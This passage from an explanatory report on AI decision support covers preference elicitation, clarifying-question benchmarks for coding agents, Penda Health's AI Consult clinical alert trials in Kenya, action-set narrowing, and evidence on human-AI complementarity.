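The last column is the *value of information*, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the final suggestion. "Morning or afternoon?" gains as much information as any yes-or-no question can, but it is worthless here because there are no afternoon slots to suggest. "Is it Tuesday morning?" gains less information but is worth 0.25. If she says yes, the scheduler picks Tuesday and is right. If she says no, it picks Thursday, which is right for two of the three remaining goals, so the expected result is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.75.

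A question is worth asking if its value exceeds the burden of answering it. Some questions are useless alone but make a later question useful, so a careful adviser has to plan ahead. Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) handles this by treating the whole conversation as one decision problem. Every question adds to the burden, and the program can stop asking and recommend something at any point.

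*CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write code. It proposes that an agent first look widely for possible questions, then keep those whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. With at most five questions per task, this method struck a better balance than three alternatives between finding the necessary questions and avoiding needless ones.

### Constraints, comparisons and open questions

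These calculations need a list of possible goals and a list of possible answers. How easily an adviser can get these lists depends on how the person expresses what she wants.

A *stated constraint* such as "not before 11am" can rule out dozens of options in one message, and a solver can use it directly. But the person has to know the constraint and think to mention it, and the program has to interpret her words correctly.

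A *pairwise comparison* requires less of her. She picks the better of two options, so she can express a preference that she could not have put into words. The system can easily process her answers with the softmax rule. But each answer provides at most 1 bit of information, so telling 64 equally likely goals apart takes at least six comparisons, and more if she makes mistakes. Her answers also cannot reveal a goal that the designers left out, such as being free for the school run.

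*Open questions*, such as "What would make this time better?", can reveal the school run. But nobody can list all the possible answers beforehand, so information gain is hard to calculate. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, avoided the calculation by prompting a language model to ask people questions in ordinary language. They reported early evidence that this method, GATE, was sometimes more accurate and less work for people than older methods, including having people label examples. They suggested that later work add an explicit measure of uncertainty.

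MeetMate combines these approaches. The organiser states constraints in her own words while looking at a particular suggestion, which can remind her of constraints she would not have listed at the start.

### Coding agents that guess instead of asking

A language model's questions can be worded in any way, but the model also has to detect when it needs to ask one. Most recent tests of this ability use coding agents, which are language models that write and run software for a user. These agents carry out work rather than only advise on it, but they still have to choose between asking the user and guessing.

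*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 detailed reports of software problems and had a language model write a vaguer version of each. Each agent received the vague version, while another language model played the user and had the full report. The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged them to. When the researchers required them to ask, every agent solved more problems, with improvements of up to 74% over working from the vague report alone.

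Agents encouraged to ask questions did not reliably ask at the right times. Under the strongest wording, Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished vague reports from complete ones with 89% accuracy. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report, complete or not. The Claude Sonnet models also asked better questions, because they searched the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find. Some other agents asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know.

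*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), tests agents on gaps that are harder to see at the start. The researchers removed three to five necessary details from each of 300 tasks or made them unclear. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask for help at any time, and a task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when given all the details. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. On the software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

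Trinh and colleagues chose details that an agent could not guess or look up, so these drops are probably larger than they would be in ordinary work, where a guess is often right. Their results still show that asking everything at the start is not enough. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could not. They also trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions, and it got better at asking questions and at solving the tasks.

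Newer models are good at asking clarifying questions when they are told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. In a separate run, it answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on those questions, but its software passed every test in only 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0%, and its software passed every test in 63. Models that scored higher on the questions also tended to build better software, but this may be because stronger models are better at both.

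Sometimes the user cannot answer because she doesn't know the requirement either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner how many retries she wants would not reveal this.

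Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations with coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project. In the researchers' own test, the agent could find every missing requirement in the project, but the simulated user did not know these requirements. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one. The models could ask questions and try again after hearing what had gone wrong, but this did not close the gap.

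### Chatbots and members of the public

All four of these tests used a language model in place of the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a trial with real people, and the results were much worse than tests of the models alone would suggest.

In the study, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to decide what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

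When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone correctly identified what kind of care to seek in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

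Some of the loss happened before the chatbot gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Other people limited the conversation by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A doctor would normally interview the patient, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

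Participants also lost correct answers after receiving the advice. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but many participants left it out of their own answers. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

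The chatbots made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial took place in 2024 with models that are now old, and the participants were reading about symptoms instead of feeling them. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues warn that higher medical scores need not lead to better results with real users. When they repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did poorly on different scenarios. The coding results also call for caution, because a simulated client who has the full requirements and answers every question precisely is probably easier to work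 with than a real one.

### Questions that shape the answer

The medical trial had a correct answer to communicate, whereas a preference may not exist until somebody asks about it. Lawless and colleagues review a large body of psychological research, according to which people often construct their preferences while deciding.

This happened in the user study. One participant said throughout the session that they always wanted the first time when everyone was free, but near the end they rejected such a time, 5:30pm, because they had started work at 7am. Another asked for a 15-minute break after two hours of meetings, but on reflection would give it up if the rest of the day was free.

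This is a problem for the method in the first section, which uses Bayes' rule on the assumption that the goal parameters ω stay the same while the adviser learns about them. Suppose a scheduler asks the organiser whether she wants to protect her mornings for quiet work. She had never thought about it, but it sounds sensible and she says yes. She then turns down morning meetings, and the scheduler becomes increasingly confident about a preference that its own question created. Psychologists have also found that people come to value the features of an option they chose and to care less about those of options they rejected. So consistent answers do not prove that the adviser has discovered a preference the person already had.

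One reply is that the objection applies to some preferences much more than others. A parent who has to be at the school gate at three had that constraint before the chat began. The objection is strongest for trade-offs that people rarely think about, such as whether a free morning is worth a two-day delay.

Another reply is that people construct preferences even without a machine. An organiser who scans her calendar alone is also influenced by the slot she sees first. On this view, the aim should be to help her construct the preference well. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and colleagues proposed a "building code" of guidelines for asking about values in ways that avoid known faults. Lawless and colleagues recommend showing concrete options, explaining how each relates to the person's constraints, and letting her change her mind. Seven of their ten participants preferred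 to see several suggestions at once, partly because comparing them helped people work out what they wanted.

An adviser can also ask about the same trade-off in two different ways. If the answers disagree, it should keep giving weight to several possible goals instead of treating the latest answer as correct.

None of these replies makes the questions neutral, because somebody still has to decide what the person sees first. When MeetMate offers several meeting times, it starts with the earliest high-scoring one and then adds others far from it. An organiser with no preference about the day therefore considers that earliest time first.

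## An error-checker for clinicians in Kenya

AI Consult, an adviser at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, checks what clinicians enter in patients' records and warns them if something looks wrong. It does this without being asked, unlike MeetMate, whose users have to request a meeting time. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, spend another as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

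### From a button to a background check

The first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, worked only on request. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose the kind of feedback she wanted, and read a reply from an OpenAI language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports, from system logs, that use rose from 4% to 47% over the first eight months, so the 60% figure probably describes a later period.

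Asking for advice interrupted the visit, and clinicians often didn't bother when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool they have to ask for help. A clinician who has mistaken an unusual illness for a common one sees no reason to click the button.

For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the first version for advice. The panel rated 86% of the replies helpful, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of visits. The panel also found potentially harmful advice in 115 replies (7.8%), which clinicians followed fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. So clinicians at the same clinics relied on the system both too little and too much. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed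 by the advice. Penda's own audit of 100 earlier replies had found no harmful advice, which suggests that the two sets of reviewers used different standards.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. It covers five parts of the record: vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, and medication. When the clinician finishes one part and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it, and an action to consider.

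| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but she can open it |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

She can acknowledge a red alert and leave her decision as it was. If she changes the record, the model checks it again.

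In one case, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old. A blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician had not listed. A red alert flagged the omission, and she added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The alert did not include the child's negative strep test, which made bacterial tonsillitis less likely.

Yellow alerts can matter too. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert suggested checking his heart because his pulse was fast. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The model had only the recorded heart rate, so it could not have detected the murmur itself.

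### Standards written into a prompt

AI Consult's standard of good care comes from prompts that Penda's staff wrote, one for each part of the record. Each prompt describes the clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines, defines the three colours and gives examples of them. Penda did not train the model on its own cases. AI Consult also does not learn from its users' reactions, unlike the simulated travel adviser, which started with no idea what its user liked.

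Many of the instructions stop the model from applying the standards of a richer health system. For example, they tell the model not to expect a blood pressure reading for a child under 12, and not to count a test as missing if only a larger hospital would do it. Local knowledge also matters for small things like abbreviations. The first version once expanded "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

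Rules written in ordinary prose are easy to change, but they can contradict each other. For example, the vital-signs prompt classes a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate as yellow in one place and red further down.

Every check is a new conversation with the model, containing only the standard prompt and the current patient's record. If a clinician rejects the same advice 40 times, she is no less likely to get it again. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after she had noted that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. To fix this, Penda's staff would have to edit the prompt for everybody. A patient's wish to avoid a blood test can affect the alerts only if the clinician types it in.

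AI Consult does not estimate anyone's goal parameters (ω in the first section). It doesn't need to, because clinicians and their employer largely agree on what counts as a mistake, such as leaving anaemia untreated, whereas there is no guideline for how a traveller should spend her Saturday.

### Alert fatigue

People who get too many warnings begin to ignore them, including the important ones. This is called *alert fatigue*, and much of Penda's design work went into avoiding it.

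In early tests, the model gave red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to take histories very differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered red alerts, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and diagnose patients. The thresholds depend partly on how much interruption clinicians will tolerate, much like the fixed penalty for each piece of advice in Chen and colleagues' *Flappy Bird* experiment.

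The software caused some unnecessary alerts. Acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which triggered a check of whatever the clinician was still typing. That check often produced another red alert about the unfinished notes, and acknowledging that alert triggered another check. The engineers fixed this by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks.

The first design had only red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell to flag less serious problems without interrupting clinicians, and the green tick because they were waiting to see whether an alert would come.

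The timing of the advice also mattered. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward. Checking after each field gave the clinician the advice earlier. During the rollout, however, so many checks ran at once that replies came too late to be useful, and engineers had to rework the code to get the average response time below three seconds.

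### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the visits of 57 clinicians who had the tool with those of 49 who did not. They report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

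After a month to learn the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

During the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment were small enough to be due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. To get the same figure for clinicians without the tool, it ran the model on their visits but didn't show them the results. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were.

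Penda responded with coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, managers praised clinicians who used it well, and every clinician with the tool learned how her rate of unresolved red alerts compared with her peers'. The rate dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The benefit in the study therefore came from both the software and the coaching.

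Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians without the tool. Korom and colleagues think that clinicians were learning from the alerts to avoid common errors. Clinicians may also have learned how to write notes that the model doesn't flag.

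The same doubt applies to the doctors' ratings, because the doctors saw only the records. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. But the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which is harder to explain by longer notes. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only moderately more often than chance about whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

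Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One was an infant with a low oxygen level. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but early in the rollout red alerts did not always appear on screen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician did not have the tool, though the hidden checks had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs. None of the 12 reports involved advice that created a new danger.

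Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes the model. The company also funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the records, and took part in the analysis. OpenAI's involvement doesn't make the result wrong, but it was a good reason for other researchers to run a trial that measured what happened to patients.

### No clear effect on patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published such a trial in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The trial was *cluster-randomised*, meaning that the researchers assigned all of a clinician's patients to the same group. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had AI Consult.

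The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

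The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. The raw odds ratio, which is the odds with the tool divided by the odds without it, is 1.08, so the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool. But the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool.

The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The two groups of patients came from very different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

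| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic but worse with it overall, because most patients treated with the tool attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. Something similar probably happened in the trial, where the estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics.

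The adjusted odds ratio is the better estimate, but it doesn't show that the tool worked. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, including no effect. The raw difference of eight patients is even less informative. With so few failures in total, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

NPR reported the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio, but the actual number of failures was higher with the tool.

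The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an on-screen warning. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, his colleague Alastair Denniston gives another reason a benefit may be hard to detect: many primary care patients have illnesses that pass by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

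The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, in mostly the same clinics. Some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it that spring. If they had learned anything lasting from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

The quality of the records did improve. The family doctors rated 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about 4 cents.

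### A thousand red alerts

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. They rated 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Refusals and full acceptances together made up only 42.7% of cases, so at least 28.9% of all cases must have been partial responses that the reviewers judged unjustified. A clinician might, for example, stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not arrange the follow-up visit that the same alert recommended.

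Going by the reviewers' judgement, this is underreliance on a large scale. De Peuter and Kaski count the freedom to ignore bad suggestions as an advantage of advice, but here it also kept much sound advice from having its full effect. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

But the reviewers worked from the record, and the clinician, who saw the patient, may have known things it left out, such as that a mother could not afford another test or that a child who looked ill on paper was running around the room. She may also have acted on an alert without writing it down. The reviewers could see the model's advice when they judged her response, and a confident, well-written recommendation may have influenced their judgment.

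Advice can also be safe without being useful. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. A clinician with a full waiting room might reasonably skip a harmless extra question that a reviewer with more time would have asked.

The review also covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often the model missed a serious mistake and returned green. The trial did not have the model make decisions alone, so it cannot test for complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

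It would be risky for clinicians to simply obey red alerts. At least 42 of the 1,000 contained advice that the reviewers considered somewhat unsafe or worse, and in experiments described later in this report, doctors accepted wrong advice. The coaching in the 2025 study pushed clinicians towards compliance. Among those who left the fewest red alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts fell from 20% of visits to zero. A clinician who clears every red alert will probably act on a bad one eventually, or reword her notes until the warning goes away. She still has final authority, but overruling an alert is harder when a ranking counts every unresolved one against her.

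A short explanation for each unresolved alert would help reviewers tell whether the clinician had considered the warning and rejected it or had just clicked it away. Writing these explanations would take time, though, and Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour.

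## A system that narrows the options and leaves the last choice to the person

Penda's clinicians could acknowledge a red alert and carry on as before. A designer can prevent this by making the machine's advice impossible to ignore. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI agent gives every available action a value. The system blocks the actions with low values, and the person has to pick from the rest, called the *action set*.

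The idea began with tasks that have a single right answer, such as naming what is in a picture. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed giving an expert a shortlist of labels and requiring her to choose from it. If she could choose a label outside the list, good results would depend on her knowing when the list was wrong, which is hard to learn. Straitouri and colleagues apply the same approach to a series of decisions in which each choice changes the next situation.

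### How the set is built

The system rescales the AI's values so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then keeps every action that scores close enough to the best one:

$$C = \{a : \tilde{q}(a) + W \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\tilde{q}(a)$ is the rescaled value of action *a*, *W* is a small random boost, and ε is the width of the set. At ε = 0 the person can choose only the AI's highest-valued action, apart from near-ties, and at ε = 1 she can choose any action.

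Suppose a travel app scores five ideas for a Saturday: museum 1, market 0.92, coastal walk 0.85, castle 0.45 and aquarium 0. The museum is the best choice on 70% of Saturdays. On the other 30% the sun is out and the walk is best, but the app has no weather data, so its scores never change. The traveller can see the weather, but she always overrates the castle and the aquarium.

To put numbers on this, suppose she chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1. The right option looks worth 3 to her, the castle and the aquarium look worth 2.5 each, and the other two look worth 1 each. Ignoring the random boost, her chances of picking the right option are:

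| Width ε | Options she can choose | Museum is best (70% of days) | Walk is best (30% of days) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Museum | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | Museum, market | 0.88 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | Museum, market, walk | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | All but the aquarium | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | All five | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On a sunny day the app's top choice is wrong, but at a width of 0.2 the set still includes the walk, and she usually picks it. The app alone is right 70% of the time and she alone 40%, but together they are right 79% of the time. A slightly narrower set is worse than giving her no choice, because it includes a distracting option but not the walk. A wider set also restores the options that tempt her. If the museum were best on 90% of Saturdays, the best width would be zero, and the app would make the choice alone.

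When only two actions are available, the rescaling gives one a score of 1 and the other 0, however close the AI's original values were, so almost any width below 1 leaves the person with no choice.

### Learning the width

Nobody knows the best width in advance, because it depends on how people choose. Straitouri and colleagues find it by trial. Their search program splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play several games at the midpoint of each half. It drops any part of the range that does clearly worse than the best part, halves each remaining part, and repeats the test with more games at each midpoint.

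The search works only if similar widths give similar results, which the random boost is meant to ensure. Without the boost, the walk would enter the traveller's set abruptly at a width of 0.15 instead of becoming more likely to appear as the width approaches that point. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the boost makes the average score change gradually with ε. But with the settings in their experiment, the proof allows a slope of more than a million. They ran the search assuming the slope was at most 150, so in practice the method relies on the real curve being much smoother than the proof guarantees.

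The program also needs a score at the end of every game. It never estimates the person's goal parameters (ω), so somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a good result.

### The wildfire game

The experiment used a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread to healthy tiles next to burning ones. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles at the end. The AI was trained on 150,000 simulated games. During play, the system faded out the burning tiles that the player could not select.

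Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, who played ten games each. They tested about 40 widths, with some 400 games at each. The reward was roughly minus the number of tiles lost. At the best width, players' reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing without help and 2.31% better than that of the AI playing alone. For example, if people alone lost 50 tiles on average, the AI alone would lose 36.0 and players using the system would lose 35.2.

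Most of the improvement came from the AI, and the players' choices saved less than one extra tile per game in this example. That gain over the AI alone was statistically significant, and several widths beat both the AI and the unaided players. But the researchers measured the margin on the same games that showed which width was best, which tends to overstate its advantage.

The researchers tested the search program on recorded results from these games, and it got closer to the best width than an evenly spaced grid did with the same number of games. One example run was allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice the number that people had played. A hospital or a fire service could not easily collect that many scored decisions.

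### Whether she still has final authority

One can argue that she does. Nothing happens until she picks, and she can use information that the AI lacks, as the traveller did with the weather. Other limits on choice are common and rarely controversial. A doctor who prescribes from her hospital's list of approved drugs is still seen as the one treating the patient. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* also points out that people narrow down their options before deciding anyway.

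The objection is that final authority includes the power to reject a suggestion, and the person cannot reject the set. A doctor can ask the people who wrote a hospital's drug list for an exception, whereas the AI draws up a new list at every step. The restriction can also cause a mistake by leaving out the right answer when the person would have found it alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) calls this *counterfactual harm*.

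The case against is stronger. The set lets her choose among actions the AI rates almost equally, but prevents her from choosing one it rates poorly, which is when a right to refuse matters most. Straitouri and colleagues themselves call ε the level of human agency, and say she has none when ε = 0.

There is still a good practical argument for restricting people to the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the set, with a lenient one that let them choose outside it. The strict version did better at every useful setting. In the lenient version, people found the right answer outside the set in fewer cases than they answered wrongly when the right answer was in it.

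That result concerns averages on an image-labelling task. An organisation that cares mainly about its overall error rate might accept occasional harm in return for that result. The harm is harder to accept where hiding one option could lead to a death, and a clinician would reasonably want a way to reopen the full list, even if average accuracy fell somewhat.

### How often the pair beats both

The wildfire players and their AI did better together than either did alone. This result, called complementarity, is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people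 or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

According to a summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a human and an AI working together did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). This is probably because a person who is good at a task can also tell when the AI's answer is worth taking.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 newer papers that tested only generative systems. The pair again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of these experiments could not have detected a failure of complementarity. Pairs did relatively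 better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which fits the wildfire result, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers made only small checks.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. It re-analyses all 74 studies behind the 2024 result and argues that they were designed with too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since people in an experiment often use an AI for the first time and may never find out which of its answers were wrong. But this argument does not explain the Kenyan trial, where many clinicians had months of practice and still fully followed only a fifth of red alerts.

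Reviews of clinical studies show a similar gap. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a doctor, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the same analysis, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

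Human-AI teams look better when they are compared only with unaided people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits, though they usually measured performance on a single task rather than patient outcomes. For a clinic that will not let a machine decide alone, an improvement over unaided clinicians may be all that matters. Complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person and the machine working alone, matters when someone proposes to remove the clinician or claims that keeping one makes the system safer.

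### Different mistakes, and knowing whom to trust

Two things have to be true for a pair to beat both of its members. Their mistakes must fall on different cases, and someone must be able to tell who is right when they disagree. An invented set of 100 diagnoses shows how much each matters:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 60 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong | 20 | 10 |

The AI is right 80 times and the clinician 70 times. If the clinician always knew whom to trust, together they would be right 90 times. But they disagree about 30 cases, and if she settled those by tossing a coin, they would be right 75 times, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 20 of the 30 correctly. If the AI were right in every case she got right, the pair could not beat the AI, however good her judgement.

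*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a more general result by Donahue and colleagues. In a model that compares the error rates of a person and a machine on each type of case, complementarity is impossible if one of them is at least as accurate as the other on every type.

Some evidence suggests that people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found systematic differences in diagnosis, and that groups of several people and several AIs were the most accurate. The researchers used written case descriptions, not real patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) found no published table like the one above that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on cases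 from a site that uses the model. Without such a table, a clinic cannot know how much its clinicians and its AI could gain from each other.

An AI can help with the second condition by showing how confident it is, provided its confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this by AUC, the probability that an AI is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. A 0.1 increase in AUC raised the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, relative to the better of the two alone, by about 2 percentage points. Explanations may also help, but their record is more mixed.

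With action sets, the AI excludes some options and the person chooses among the rest, so nobody has to work out whom to trust in each case. This works only if the AI is better at spotting bad options than at picking the best one, as the travel app was.

### Choosing the kind of support for each person

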